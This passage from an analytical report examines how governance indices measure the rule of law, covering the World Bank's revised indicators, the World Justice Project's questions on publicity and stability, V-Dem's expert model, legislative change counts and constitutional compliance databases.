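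The team also tightened its rules for sources, requiring documented methods and excluding data produced by a single national government. It dropped three sources and added three household surveys: the Arab Barometer, the Asian Barometer and the Eurobarometer. The most important loss for congruence is the French development agency's Institutional Profiles Database. An earlier version of the World Bank's *Rule of Law*, from before the revision, lists 18 indicators from this database, including how far the authorities enforce court orders, whether the state puts arbitrary pressure on private property, and whether it had withdrawn from contracts in the past three years without paying compensation. Those questions came closer to congruence than most of what remains, though it makes sense to exclude governments' ratings of other governments.

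Other changes moved the dimension towards a substantive conception of the rule of law. The new list adds ratings of torture and disappearances from the Human Rights Measurement Initiative, a general human rights rating from the Economist Intelligence Unit, and the World Justice Project's factor on fundamental rights. A state that publishes and follows its laws but denies people basic rights should therefore do worse than it did under the old method.

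The team also removed 27 political indicators: 15 on freedom of association and assembly, nine on general political culture and three on international conflict. It kept political indicators only where research links them to economic or development outcomes. This standard differs from content validity, because freedom of assembly is part of holding a government to account even if economists have written little about its effect on growth. All 27 came from Voice and Accountability or Political Stability, so this step removed none from Rule of Law. Scores with and without the 27 indicators correlate at 0.99.

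An advisory committee of 16 experts supported keeping the six dimensions and the model, with the change that allows global trends. The team itself added the absolute scale and the review of political indicators.

For Rule of Law, the new data account for most of the difference between the old and revised scores for 2023. Anyone who compares a score downloaded before December 2025 with one downloaded later may mistake a change of method for a change in the country. *Reproducibility Package for The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Romano, Loayza and colleagues, 2026) provides the code and most of the data, but rerunning all the calculations requires buying the commercial ratings.

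### What the margins of error permit

In 2024 the World Bank could tell apart 69 percent of all pairs of countries on Rule of Law, compared with 55 percent on Political Stability. With 200 countries there are 19,900 pairs, and in about 6,200 of them the data don't show which country has the better rule of law. The scores can reliably distinguish countries near the top from countries near the bottom, but a difference of a few places in the ranking usually isn't meaningful.

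Changes over time are harder to establish. Jiang and colleagues count a change between 2004 and 2024 as significant only if the 90 percent ranges for the two years don't overlap. By this standard, about 8 percent of countries declined on Rule of Law. An average of about 7 percent improved across the six dimensions, with little variation between them. So roughly 85 percent of countries showed no significant change in Rule of Law over the two decades.

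Some of these countries probably did change, since requiring ranges not to overlap is a strict test. If the errors in the two years are unrelated and equally large, the ranges for an unchanged country would fail to overlap only about 2 percent of the time, rather than 10 percent. Errors also tend to persist, and the persistent part cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. For example, a risk firm that is too harsh on a country in 2004 may well be too harsh in 2024. However, shared pessimism among experts would appear in the model as a real decline.

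If margins of error are ignored, 53 percent of countries had a lower Rule of Law score in 2024 than in 2004, and 47 percent had a higher one. The World Bank finds no clear global trend in this dimension since 1996, while the World Justice Project reports more declines than improvements for nine years in a row. Both findings can be true because the Project counts every decline, however small, and those nine years cover only the later part of the Bank's period.

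The Bank calculates its range for the world average by removing a random tenth of countries, recomputing the average and repeating this 1,000 times. This measures how much the average depends on which countries it includes but leaves out the uncertainty in each country's score, so the ranges are probably too narrow. Even these ranges show no clear trend in Rule of Law, so wider ones wouldn't either.

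### World Justice Project data inside the Bank's scores

The World Justice Project supplies data to five of the Bank's six dimensions. Government Effectiveness is the exception.

| World Justice Project factor | World Bank dimension |
|---|---|
| 1. Constraints on government powers | Voice and Accountability; Rule of Law |
| 2. Absence of corruption | Control of Corruption |
| 3. Open government | Voice and Accountability |
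| 4. Fundamental rights | Voice and Accountability; Rule of Law |
| 5.1 Control of crime | Rule of Law |
| 5.2 Limits on civil conflict | Political Stability |
| 6. Regulatory enforcement | Regulatory Quality |
| 7. Civil justice | Rule of Law |
| 8. Criminal justice | Rule of Law |

Before the revision, only the control of crime, civil justice and criminal justice counted towards the Bank's Rule of Law score. The Bank now also lets an indicator count towards two dimensions, as factors 1 and 4 do, which further raises the correlation between dimensions.

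The World Bank averages the World Justice Project's five Rule of Law entries into one number, so crime control makes up a fifth of the Project's contribution, compared with about 4 percent of the Project's own overall score. The Bank's Rule of Law score leaves out regulatory enforcement, which covers, for example, whether licensing clerks meet a thirty-day deadline.

Because of this overlap, the Bank's score falls when the Project's experts lower a country's scores. According to Jiang and colleagues, the Project is also one of the sources with larger weights in several dimensions. A large weight is a sign that the Project's scores already agreed with those of the other sources.

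But the overlap probably explains only a small part of the agreement between the two indices. Removing any single source, including the Project, leaves the Bank's scores almost unchanged, so the Project's scores must agree closely with sources it had no part in producing. For a cleaner comparison, a researcher could compare the Project's scores with Bank scores calculated without them. Even then, Freedom House and V-Dem, which the Project uses as outside checks on its own index, are among the seven sources that anchor the Bank's Rule of Law score.

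## Measuring whether laws are public and stable

A law can be public and stable before any official applies it. The World Justice Project scores whether laws are public under a heading that covers more than law, and it no longer scores stability. The World Bank scores neither separately. Other organisations ask experts about several formal qualities of law in one question, or use official records to count changes in the law.

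### The questions about published law

The relevant score in the World Justice Project's index is sub-factor 3.1, "Publicized laws and government data". The World Justice Project (2019) published a table of variables for that year's edition that gives the wording of each question and how staff average the answers. Half of the sub-factor 3.1 score is the average of nine survey questions about laws and legal information, and the other half is a single outside rating, an open data index.

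| Statement that respondents rate | Who rates it | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Local government provides easily understood information on legal rights | All four expert groups | Clarity, but of the information and not the law |
| The basic laws are available in all official languages | Households | Publicity |
| The basic laws are available in all official languages | Civil, criminal and labour law experts | Publicity |
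| The government tries to make laws available in other widely spoken languages | All four expert groups | Publicity |
| National regulations come out on time | Civil law, labour law and health experts | Publicity |
| Administrative regulations cost little to obtain | Civil law, labour law and health experts | Publicity |
| The highest court's decisions come out on time | Civil, criminal and labour law experts | Publicity |
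| Draft bills reach the public on time | Civil law experts | Participation in lawmaking |
| Radio or television broadcasts legislative proceedings | Civil law experts | Participation in lawmaking |

Respondents have four answers to choose from, which run from "strongly agree" (1) to "strongly disagree" (0).

The open data half of the score for publicised laws has little to do with law. Open data ratings mostly cover datasets such as budgets, election results and maps, and legislation is only one of many. A government could therefore raise its score for publicised laws by putting better maps online. This arrangement seems to have continued in 2025, when third parties supplied 12.5 percent of the data for open government, exactly half of one of its four sub-factors. According to the World Justice Project's *Index Methodology 2025* (2025), the 2025 edition also kept every question from the 2024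 edition.

Sub-factor 3.1 makes up 3.1 percent of the overall score. The nine questions make up half of the sub-factor, so together they account for about 1.6 percent of the overall score, and each one for about 0.17 percent. Suppose a country's finance ministry stops publishing its regulations, other ministries do the same, and the country's scores on the two questions about regulations fall from 1 to 0. The average of the nine questions falls by 0.22, the sub-factor score by 0.11, the open government score by 0.028 and the overall score by 0.0035. After rounding, the overall score would more likely than not be unchanged.

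### What the questions miss

For the question about national regulations, the Project defines "timely" as within the deadline set by the country's own law. An expert should disagree with the statement if a ministry has ten days to publish and usually takes fifteen, but agree if the law allows a year and the ministry takes eleven months. The question therefore measures whether officials obey the law on publication, which is a form of congruence. It measures publicity only where that law is strict.

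Eight of the nine questions go to experts, who have the least trouble finding the law. A lawyer whose firm subscribes to a legal database may well agree that regulations cost little to obtain, while a pharmacist without one may not know that a regulation exists. The other question goes to households and concerns "the basic laws", which most people would take to mean something like the constitution and the main codes, not a decree on import duties.

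All nine statements are also favourable to the government, so agreeing always raises the score. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, and this tendency is stronger in some countries than in others. Elsewhere in the index, the Project guards against this by including unfavourable statements, for example that the chief executive rules without regard to legislative checks, but it includes none here.

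No question covers secret rules, so a ministry that keeps such rules hidden does better than one whose secret rules leak. The questions also leave out internal directives, in which a ministry tells its staff how to interpret a published rule. These can matter more than the rule itself. If a statute requires importers to show "adequate" storage and an internal circular defines adequate as 200 square metres, an importer needs the circular to know how much storage is enough.

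For several years, the United States government collected telephone records in bulk under a public statute, relying on an interpretation that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had accepted in secret. The public learned of that interpretation only from leaks in 2013. Hardly anyone could have worked out from the statute's text what it allowed. The Project's question about court decisions would not have caught this secret interpretation, because it covers only the highest court.

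The nine questions also don't capture backdating. A ministry can apply a decree in March, print it in June and date it February. Experts might mark the ministry down for lateness if they notice and if the country has a publication deadline. But the questions don't distinguish a rule published late before anyone enforced it from one published late after someone had already lost a shipment because of it. Fuller would count the second case as retroactive law, which is a separate failure from late publication and usually a worse one.

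The World Bank's Voice and Accountability dimension has the same gaps because it includes the Project's open government score. Another quarter of that score measures civic participation, including the likelihood that police will beat a peaceful demonstrator. The Bank averages open government with two other Project factors, so the nine questions make up one twenty-fourth, or about 4 percent, of the Project's contribution to Voice and Accountability. The Project is only one of many sources for that dimension. A researcher who wants the nine answers has to use the Project's own data, because they cannot be recovered from the Bank's score.

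### How stability left the index

The World Justice Project still includes stability in its definition of the rule of law. One of its four principles, "just law", requires the law to be clear, publicised and stable. Early editions of its index included all three in the scores.

The 2010 edition of the Rule of Law Index had a separate factor called "Clear, Publicized and Stable Laws". *Rule of Law Index 2011* (Agrast, Botero and Ponce, 2011) merged it with the factor on open government. Three of the merged factor's six sub-factors still concerned the form of law: whether the public can understand the laws, whether the laws are public and accessible, and whether they are stable. The other three concerned petitions, draft laws and official information.

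In the World Justice Project's *WJP Rule of Law Index 2014* (2014), open government had only four sub-factors. Clarity no longer had its own, but "The laws are stable" remained as sub-factor 3.2 and made up a quarter of the factor's score and about 3 percent of the overall score. The Project justified including publicity, accessibility and stability on the grounds that people need all three to know what the law permits and prohibits.

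The World Justice Project dropped stability from its *WJP Rule of Law Index 2015* (2015). From then on, the factor's four sub-factors were publicised laws and government data, the right to information, civic participation and complaint mechanisms. The factor had four sub-factors before the change too, so the Project replaced stability rather than cutting it to shorten the index.

The World Justice Project's current description of the factors doesn't explain the change. Most likely, the Project changed its idea of what open government is for. In 2015 it also published an Open Government Index with the same four dimensions. It now defines an open government as one that shares information, gives people the means to hold it to account and encourages them to take part in policy. Publishing laws fits that definition well enough, but keeping them stable doesn't, since a government can change its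 tax code often and still be open about it.

None of the 44 current sub-factors, under open government or any other factor, covers the stability of laws. In the 2019 variable table, the open government section, where stability used to belong, has no question about how often laws change, and neither do the sections on constraints on government and corruption. Any such question elsewhere in the table would count only toward a score for something else. Regulatory enforcement is the closest factor, but its sub-factors concern delay, due process, improper influence, expropriation and whether officials enforce the rules, so a country could rewrite its labour code every year without lowering its score on any of them.

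The score leaves out stability, which is part of the Project's definition, so it fails the Project's own standard of content validity. Stability should be scored even if, as one defence of the omission goes, it isn't worth much by itself. Agrast and colleagues quote Arthur Chaskalson, a former Chief Justice of South Africa, who observed that the apartheid government's laws were clear, public and stable, and that officials and judges upheld them, but that the substantive component was missing. His point is a good reason to score fundamental rights as well, which the Project does. A sub-factor on stable law should have given apartheid South Africa a high mark, which would have shown readers that the country's problem lay elsewhere.

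A better defence is that surveys are a poor way to measure stability. Experts asked whether laws are stable may think of the government's survival or a recent dispute over a tax bill, and their sense of how much change is normal depends on what they are used to. If this was the Project's concern, official records would have been the natural replacement.

### V-Dem's five-part question

V-Dem, the academic dataset on democracy, still covers stability in an expert question titled "Transparent laws with predictable enforcement" (v2cltrnslw). V-Dem asks experts whether a country's laws are clear, well publicised, consistent with each other, relatively stable from year to year and predictably enforced. This single question covers five of Fuller's eight principles, omitting generality, non-retroactivity and the possibility of obeying. No other widely used question comes closer to formal legality,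 and V-Dem has answers for most countries going back many decades.

Experts choose one of five levels:

- 0: Transparency and predictability hardly exist, and officials make or enforce law in a completely arbitrary way.
- 1: Both are severely limited, and arbitrary lawmaking or enforcement is more common than not.
- 2: Both are somewhat limited. Lawmaking is mostly not arbitrary, but enforcement is rather arbitrary in some parts of the country.
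- 3: Both are fairly strong, and arbitrariness is unusual.
- 4: Both are very strong.

The answer levels don't match the question. The question lists five qualities, but the answers describe only how arbitrary lawmaking and enforcement are. If a country's parliament publishes every statute in plain language, its officials apply the statutes faithfully, and its tax code changes every month after a proper debate, nothing there is arbitrary. An expert who goes by the answers would therefore choose 4, while one who remembers the words "relatively stable" in the question would choose 3 or 2. Level 2 is also hard to use for a country where enforcement is reliable but ministries issue secret decrees, because it describes a country where lawmaking is mostly not arbitrary but enforcement sometimes is.

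The same number can thus stand for very different legal systems. An expert may give a 2 because police in the provinces do as they like, because nobody can keep up with the amendments, or because the gazette comes out six months late. The number doesn't show which problem the expert had in mind, though each calls for a different response from someone deciding whether to rely on the law.

V-Dem doesn't simply average its experts' answers. It aims for at least five experts per question and country, and it combines them with a statistical model that allows for strict and lenient raters. The model assumes that each country has a true level, z, in each year, and that each expert has personal thresholds at which one answer gives way to the next. In simplified form:

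P(expert r answers k or lower) = Φ(γ(r,k) − β(r) × z)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number into a probability. γ(r,k) is the threshold above which expert r moves from answer k to the next one up, and β(r) is her reliability, or how closely her answers follow the true level.

Suppose z is 0.6 and two experts both have a reliability of 1. The strict expert moves from a rating of 2 to 3 at 1.0, and the lenient one at 0.2. The strict expert then answers 2 or lower with probability Φ(0.4), about 66 percent, and the lenient one with probability Φ(−0.4), about 34 percent. They will often rate the same country differently even though they see the same thing, and the model accounts for this instead of treating it as real disagreement. To estimate the thresholds, V-Dem asks some experts to rate more than one country, and has experts rate short descriptions of invented countries.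 A strict expert gives the invented countries low ratings too. The model works better than a simple average when different experts rate different countries, as is nearly always the case.

The model can't correct for a question that covers several things, and it may make the problem worse. It estimates each expert's reliability mainly from agreement with the others, much as the World Bank's model does for its sources. Suppose four experts judge a country by the behaviour of its police and courts, while a fifth, a tax lawyer, judges it by how often the rules change. If the four experts' ratings move together over the years while the tax lawyer's follow the pace of amendments, the model will tend to treat her as unreliable and give her ratings little weight, although she may be the only one who knows anything about stability. The result then leans towards whichever quality most experts think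 of first, which is probably enforcement, since arbitrary policing is more visible than sloppy drafting.

V-Dem could fix this by splitting the question into five. That would take more expert time and interrupt a long data series, but a separate answer on stability alone would fill the gap that the World Justice Project left in 2015.

### An index for companies and an index of freedom

Two recent indices deal with clarity and predictability more directly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby in the United States, published the sixth edition of its index, the *Global Rule of Law and Business Dashboard 2026*, in June 2026. It covers 149 markets. Earlier editions grouped other organisations' indicators under five qualities: transparency, predictability, stability, accountability and due process. Transparency meant that companies can easily find and understand the rules. Stability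 meant that rules stay coherent from one administration to the next, without arbitrary or retroactive changes. These definitions are closer to Fuller's requirements than anything in the World Justice Project's current list, and most other indices leave out retroactivity.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which sponsors the dashboard, has an interest in the result. It describes the dashboard as a tool to "elevate issues of corporate concern" and to make the business case for transparency and good governance. Companies' views of stability aren't neutral. If a country raises its minimum wage every January by a published formula, the rule is predictable, but an employer may see each increase as another change. A twenty-year tax exemption for foreign investors looks like welcome stability to them. Whoever chooses the indicators decides whether a change such as a new pollution limit lowers a country's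 score.

The data can still be accurate despite this interest. Investors watch changes in the law closely and lose money when they miss one, so they are probably better informed about commercial rules than a random household. But the dashboard provides little evidence about whether a tenant or a street vendor can rely on the law. The 2014 edition of the World Justice Project's index also lists the Chamber among its supporters.

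The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also changed its method between the fifth and sixth editions. Its *Global Rule of Law and Business Dashboard Technical Appendix* (2026) reconstructs the 2021 scores so that readers can separate the effects of the new method from changes in the countries. The reconstructed scores are therefore better for studying trends than the published 2021 scores.

The Atlantic Council's *2026 Freedom and Prosperity Indexes* cover 171 countries over thirty years. In recent editions, the legal part of the freedom index had five components: clarity of the law, judicial independence and effectiveness, bureaucratic quality and corruption, security, and the size of the informal economy. Only clarity concerns the form of law. That component very probably rests on V-Dem's question, because hardly any other dataset covers the clarity of laws for so many countries and years.

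If so, the clarity score reflects all five qualities in V-Dem's question, and it could fall because policing got worse even if the statutes stayed just as readable. It also couldn't confirm V-Dem's findings, since it would be the same set of answers. The Atlantic Council reports that adherence to the rule of law has declined sharply since 2020. This may be true, but it concerns the legal part as a whole, and four of the five components can fall without any law becoming harder to find or understand.

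### Counting the changes

Official records avoid most of these difficulties and do not depend on a panel's judgment. Researchers can use the dates in a gazette to work out how often parliament amends the tax code, how long a provision stays in force before the next change, how many days pass between publication and entry into force, and what share of laws go through an urgent procedure.

The European Commission uses some of these figures in its annual Rule of Law Report, published since 2020. The chapter on each member state includes a part on how the country prepares and enacts its laws. Commission staff look at how often parliaments use fast-track procedures and governments legislate by decree. They describe their findings in prose and don't score them.

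The Commission has repeatedly criticised Romania's government, for example, for using emergency ordinances so often. Such an ordinance has the force of law once the government has sent it to parliament and published it. Romania numbers its emergency ordinances from 1 each year, and Emergency Ordinance 114 of 2018 dates from the end of December, so the government issued at least 114 that year, or about one every three days. Parliament passed more than 360 laws in the same year, so emergency ordinances made up about 24 percent of the combined total.

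Ordinance 114 shows why this matters to anyone trying to plan. It introduced a tax on bank assets from 1 January 2019, a few days after it appeared in the gazette, and the government rewrote the tax in March. Despite the short notice and the quick rewrite, the ordinance would get full marks on the World Justice Project's questions about publicity, because the government published it on time, at little cost and in the official language.

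The 24 percent figure depends on which laws are counted. The Romanian constitution requires parliament to vote on every emergency ordinance, so some of the 360 laws only approve or reject an ordinance. If a hundred were of this kind, excluding them would raise the share to about 30 percent. Comparing countries is harder still. One parliament may amend forty statutes in a single act while another passes a separate act for each, so counting acts would make the second country's laws look forty times less stable. Counting amended articles is fairer, but it gives a punctuation correction the same weight as a new tax.

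A high number of amendments can also be a sign of good lawmaking. Legislators have to correct errors, respond to court rulings, adjust benefits to inflation and close loopholes. European Union member states also have to amend their national law whenever a new directive requires it.

Constitutions illustrate the problem because their amendments are few and easy to count. Hungary's Fundamental Law came into force in 2012, and parliament adopted its fifteenth amendment in April 2025, a little over one a year. Critics often cite this as evidence that the governing majority treated the constitution as ordinary legislation. Germany has amended its Basic Law more than sixty times since 1949, or at least 0.8 times a year, but few people would draw the same conclusion about Germany. Many of the German amendments settle who pays for what between the federal government and the states, and they need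 two-thirds majorities in both chambers, which usually means that the opposition has agreed. Japan hasn't amended its constitution since 1947. It is hard to tell from these three rates which country's law a person can rely on.

How much notice people get before a law changes is probably a better guide to its stability than how often it changes. Two parliaments might each amend the labour code four times a year. If one announces every change six months ahead and applies it only to new contracts, while the other passes changes overnight and applies them to contracts already signed, an employer can plan only under the first. The median number of days between publication and entry into force would distinguish the two, as would the share of provisions that apply to past conduct. Both figures can be worked out from the records, but collecting them for a hundred or more countries with different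 gazettes, languages and drafting habits would take a lot of work, which is a large part of why the global indices ask experts instead.

Legislative records show changes to a law's text but not changes in how officials or courts interpret it. Judged by its number of amendments, the American statute on telephone records would have looked quite stable during the years when the secret interpretation was in use. Companies that complain about shifting rules may also be referring to a tax office's new interpretation of an old provision. The Commission's Justice Scoreboard, a companion to the Rule of Law Report, partly addresses this with a survey in which companies can cite frequent changes in legislation, or unpredictable conduct by the authorities, as a reason to doubt that the law protects their investments.

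## Measuring whether officials act as the law says

Suppose clerks in two countries both take sixty days to issue a shopkeeper's licence, but the law allows thirty days in the first country and ninety in the second. Only the first country's clerks break the law. A survey that asks shopkeepers how long they waited, or whether the wait was unreasonable, will give both countries about the same result.

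Congruence is the hardest of the three demands to measure because it is a relation between declared rules and what officials do. Publicity and stability mostly concern the law itself, so a researcher with a complete run of the official gazette could go a long way towards measuring both. To measure congruence, she would also need a record of official conduct to compare with the law, rule by rule. Most indices record only conduct and leave the comparison to their respondents, few of whom can make it well. A shopkeeper dealing with a government office knows how long she waited but may not know the legal time limit. Her lawyer knows the limit but mostly sees the cases that went wrong, and the clerks, who know both, have reasons to hide breaches.

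People also disagree about what a rule requires. If a statute requires inspectors to give "reasonable" notice, a restaurant owner may think that one day's notice breaks the law while the ministry thinks it complies.

### Questions about officials in the World Justice Project Index

Fourteen of the World Justice Project's 44 sub-factors bear on congruence, meaning whether officials act as the law says. Together they make up about 30 percent of the overall score, but nearly all of them also depend on things other than congruence.

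| Sub-factors | Share of the overall score | What else the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on government by the legislature, the courts and auditors (three) | 6.3% | How much power the country's law gives these bodies |
| Sanctions for official misconduct | 2.1% | Whether anyone detects the misconduct |
| Lawful transition of power | 2.1% | Little else |
| Due process for people accused of crimes (two) | 3.3% | International standards, which local law may not meet |
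| Enforcement of regulations | 2.5% | Whether firms obey without pressure |
| Improper influence and due process in administration (two) | 5.0% | What respondents consider improper or fair |
| Delay in administrative proceedings | 2.5% | What respondents consider unreasonable |
| Expropriation | 2.5% | Whether the compensation is adequate |
| Government influence on civil and criminal courts (two) | 3.6% | Whether independent judges apply the law |

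Scores on the sub-factors for limits to government power don't depend on what the law says. The Project says that checks on government can rest on convention and need not be written in any legal text, which is sensible, since conventions restrain some governments quite well. Suppose, though, that a constitution lets the president legislate by decree for his whole term, and he does. Parliament doesn't limit him, so the country scores badly, although he has kept to the constitution exactly.

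Due process has a similar problem. If a statute lets the police hold suspects for thirty days without charge, police who always release them on the thirtieth day have followed the law. But the Project draws its list of fundamental rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so an expert who applies that standard will mark the country down. The expropriation sub-factor combines both kinds of question. Whether the state follows "lawful process" is a question of congruence, but whether it pays enough is not if the statute allows it to pay nothing.

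Regulatory enforcement comes closest to formal legality. The World Justice Project asks only how officials carry out the rules in areas that every country regulates to some degree, such as public health, workplace safety, the environment and commerce. It doesn't judge what a government chooses to regulate or how much. A state with lax pollution limits and strict inspectors can therefore score well.

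The Project's hypothetical cases avoid part of the problem by supplying the rule along with the facts. In one, a senior official embezzles public money, an employee reports him with sufficient proof, and the press publishes the story. Respondents choose the most likely outcome: the authorities ignore the accusation, they open an investigation that never reaches a conclusion, or they prosecute and punish him. Embezzlement is illegal almost everywhere, so respondents don't need to look up the local statute. But the case covers only what happens after a breach, so countries with very different rates of embezzlement can get the same score. It also assumes that a newspaper would print the story, which respondents in some countries will find hard to imagine.

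In another case, the environmental authority tells a factory that it is polluting a river beyond the legal limit. Respondents say whether the company will comply, whether it will bribe or pressure the officials into ignoring the breach, or whether nothing will happen. A company that obeys as soon as it is notified and one that gives in after a year of fines both count as complying, although only the second case shows much about the officials.

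Government influence on courts is better seen as a cause of incongruence than as a measure of it. A judge who takes instructions from a ministry is unlikely to rule against it when it breaks the law. But a judge free of such influence can still ignore the statute, as Krygier's example of irremovable and corrupt judges in post-communist countries suggests.

### Crime and private obedience

*A Comment on the Rule of Law Unplugged* (Staton 2010) quotes Raz's remark that the rule of law has two aspects: people should obey the law, and the law should be able to guide them. Raz concentrates on guidance. Congruence between the law and what officials do is part of guidance, because a published rule can't guide anyone if officials act on a different one. Burglary and tax evasion by private people fall under obedience.

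Many items in the indices concern whether people obey the law, including the World Justice Project's factor on order and security and the crime entries in the World Bank's Rule of Law dimension. None of these items measures congruence, which is whether officials act as the law says, even though a high burglary rate may be partly the fault of police officers who refuse to register complaints as the law requires.

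A country's score on crime items can even improve when its officials obey the law less. If police start detaining young men without the warrants that the law requires, burglaries may well fall, and the crime score would then rise.

### Comparing constitutions with conduct

Some researchers have themselves compared the text of the law with officials' conduct, mostly using constitutions. A constitution is short compared with the rest of a country's law, many constitutions contain similar rules, and other scholars have already coded nearly all of them.

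The legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg produced the first such dataset in *Sham Constitutions* (2013). As Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt (2023) describe it in *The comparative constitutional compliance database*, Law and Versteeg analysed 729 constitutions that 188 countries adopted between 1946 and 2010, and noted which of 15 rights each one guaranteed. For practice, they relied mainly on an academic dataset of governments' human rights records from 1981 to 2010. A country gets up to one point per right, depending on how well it protects that right, and its score is:

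compliance = points for practice on the guaranteed rights / number of guaranteed rights

If a country's constitution guarantees ten rights, and the state fully protects four of them and half protects two, the country scores (4 + 1) / 10 = 0.5. Rights that the constitution leaves out don't count, whether or not the state protects them.

Social rights were hard to score because Law and Versteeg had to decide, for instance, what literacy rate shows that a state has kept its promise of education. ConstitutionNet's *Constitutions…in Dictatorships?* gives the example of Niger, whose constitution guarantees health and education although fewer than 30 percent of its adults could read. Niger's government may have been too poor to do better. The article also cites North Korea, whose constitution guarantees free speech and assembly. Poverty doesn't explain why the government denies those rights.

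Subtracting a score for practice from a score for text can give a misleading measure of compliance. In an earlier study of seven rights in post-socialist countries, Metelska-Szaniawska subtracted the total for practice from the total for text and divided by seven. A state might guarantee three rights and violate all of them, but respect three others that it never guaranteed. Both totals would be 3 and the gap would be 0, as if it had respected exactly the rights it guaranteed. Gutmann and colleagues, including Metelska-Szaniawska, reject this method for measuring compliance.

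Their own database covers 14 constitutional rules in 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. The rules fall into four groups: property rights and the rule of law, political rights, civil rights, and basic human rights such as protection from torture. They score each rule in three steps:

1. **Text.** The Comparative Constitutions Project, an academic project that codes the contents of constitutions, supplies this side. Two people code each constitution independently and a third resolves their differences. One relevant clause is enough, so either a guarantee of media freedom or a ban on censorship counts as a promise of free media.
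2. **Practice.** V-Dem's experts have rated official conduct, usually on five-point scales, and a state respects a rule if it reaches one of the top two levels. Where several ratings bear on a rule, all of them must reach that level. For judicial independence, both the highest court and the lower courts have to qualify.
3. **Score.** A rule scores 1 if the constitution contains it and the state respects it, 0 if the constitution contains it and the state doesn't, and 0.5 if the constitution leaves it out.

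Within each group, Gutmann and colleagues combine the rules by factor analysis, which gives the most weight to the rules most typical of the group. They then average the four group scores and rescale the result to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all countries and years.

### Two countries with the same record

The table compares two invented countries, A and B, on six of the 14 rules. Both governments respect property, let people travel and worship freely, break up demonstrations, ban opposition parties and torture prisoners. A's constitution guarantees all six rights, but B's guarantees only the three that its government respects.

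| Rule | Practice in both countries | A's constitution | A's score | B's constitution | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property rights | Respected | Guarantee | 1 | Guarantee | 1 |
| Religious freedom | Respected | Guarantee | 1 | Guarantee | 1 |
| Free movement | Respected | Guarantee | 1 | Guarantee | 1 |
| Freedom of assembly | Violated | Guarantee | 0 | No guarantee | 0.5 |
| Right to form parties | Violated | Guarantee | 0 | No guarantee | 0.5 |
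| Protection from torture | Violated | Guarantee | 0 | No guarantee | 0.5 |

Both countries score 3/6 = 0.50 on an index of practice alone. Under the database's coding rule, with a simple average in place of factor analysis, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.75. On Law and Versteeg's share, A scores 0.50 and B scores 1.

A measure of congruence should distinguish country A from country B. Both arrest demonstrators, but only A's constitution protects the right to demonstrate. A demonstrator in A who relied on the constitution was misled about how officials would act. One in B could have read the constitution beforehand and found no protection in it, although the police may still have broken a statute when they arrested her.

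The example also shows why the measures often agree. A's compliance and practice scores are equal because its constitution guarantees everything on the list. The average constitution in the database contains 9.3 of the 14 rules, so for many countries a compliance score largely measures practice.

### What the database shows

Compliance rose over the twentieth century, mostly around 1990, at the end of the Cold War. Gutmann and colleagues found that the Czech Republic and Lithuania had the highest scores between 2010 and 2019, and Eritrea and Uzbekistan the lowest. Compliance correlates strongly with democracy (0.72) and weakly with income per head (0.26). The correlation with democracy is partly a result of how compliance is measured, because seven of the 14 rules are political or civil rights, such as free media and the right to form parties, that a country more or less has to respect to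 count as a democracy.

Compliance is about half a standard deviation higher under constitutions that allow for the dismissal of a head of state or government who violates constitutional rules, controlling for country, year and the number of rules guaranteed. Requiring office holders to swear an oath to the constitution makes no significant difference. About a quarter of the constitutions in the data have a dismissal rule, and 81 percent require an oath. The dismissal rule isn't necessarily the cause of higher compliance, because governments that are already willing to be bound may be the ones that accept it.

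V-Dem asks experts how far members of the executive respect the constitution, without limiting the question to 14 rules. Answers range from violating it "whenever they want to" without consequences to never violating it. Gutmann and colleagues object that nobody knows what the experts have in mind, or whether they go by their own reading of the constitution or by court rulings. V-Dem also has scores for Algeria before 1962, when the country had neither independence nor a constitution of its own.

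The two approaches correlate at 0.67, and their results differ most for undemocratic countries. China recently scored higher than the United States on V-Dem's direct question, a result Gutmann and colleagues find difficult to justify. Their 14 rules support that view, since China's constitution guarantees free speech and assembly. But it also declares the leadership of the Communist Party, so an expert who thinks mainly of who may govern could conclude that the Chinese executive rarely violates it. In India, the database shows a dramatic fall in constitutional compliance over the decade to 2020 that does not appear in the scores from V-Dem's direct question.

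The published article covers years up to 2020, but both of its data sources have since been updated. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *CCP Data* page lists a February 2025 version of its coding, and V-Dem now has scores for 179 countries for 2025. According to Economics of Constitutional Compliance's web page *The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database (CCCD)*, the database will be updated at least once a year, so readers should check which version a study used. V-Dem reports that more countries have fallen than risen on its democracy indices over the past decade. Constitutions seldom drop guarantees, so average compliance has probably fallen too.

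*Can new constitutions tighten the reins?* (Metelska-Szaniawska, Gutmann and Voigt, *Public Choice*, 2026) compared governments' compliance with their constitutions before and after constitutional changes in 175 countries since 1900. New constitutions improved compliance, even though they tend to place more constraints on the government, while amendments had no significant effect.

If that study used the database's main coding rule, part of the improvement may come from the scoring method. When a state that already respects free speech adds its first clause on it in a new constitution, the score for that rule rises from 0.5 to 1, even though officials behave no differently. A state that added guarantees for five such rules would gain 5 × 0.5 / 14 = 0.18 on a simple average of 14 rules. Law and Versteeg's share has the same weakness. If the state had kept five of nine promises before, the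 five new guarantees would raise its share from 0.56 to 0.71. The study's conclusion would be more secure if it also held when counting only the rules found in both the old and the new constitution.

Chilton and Versteeg (2025) argue in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* that a longer list of rights gives a government excuses to ignore the rights it dislikes. A ministry that wants to close a newspaper could, for example, cite a new right to dignity. They tested the idea with a survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile, country data from 1946 to 2018, and a case study. Gutmann and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that guaranteeing many rights isn't in itself bad for compliance, because the number of rights and compliance correlate at only 0.15. But both have grown over the decades, and this shared upward trend could hide some harm.

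A negative correlation across countries between rights on paper and rights in practice is weak evidence that the written rights did harm. According to Summary, Judgment's *Three trends in constitutional rights protection*, young countries often have long lists of rights and poor records, and are unlikely to catch up with established democracies even if the new guarantees help.

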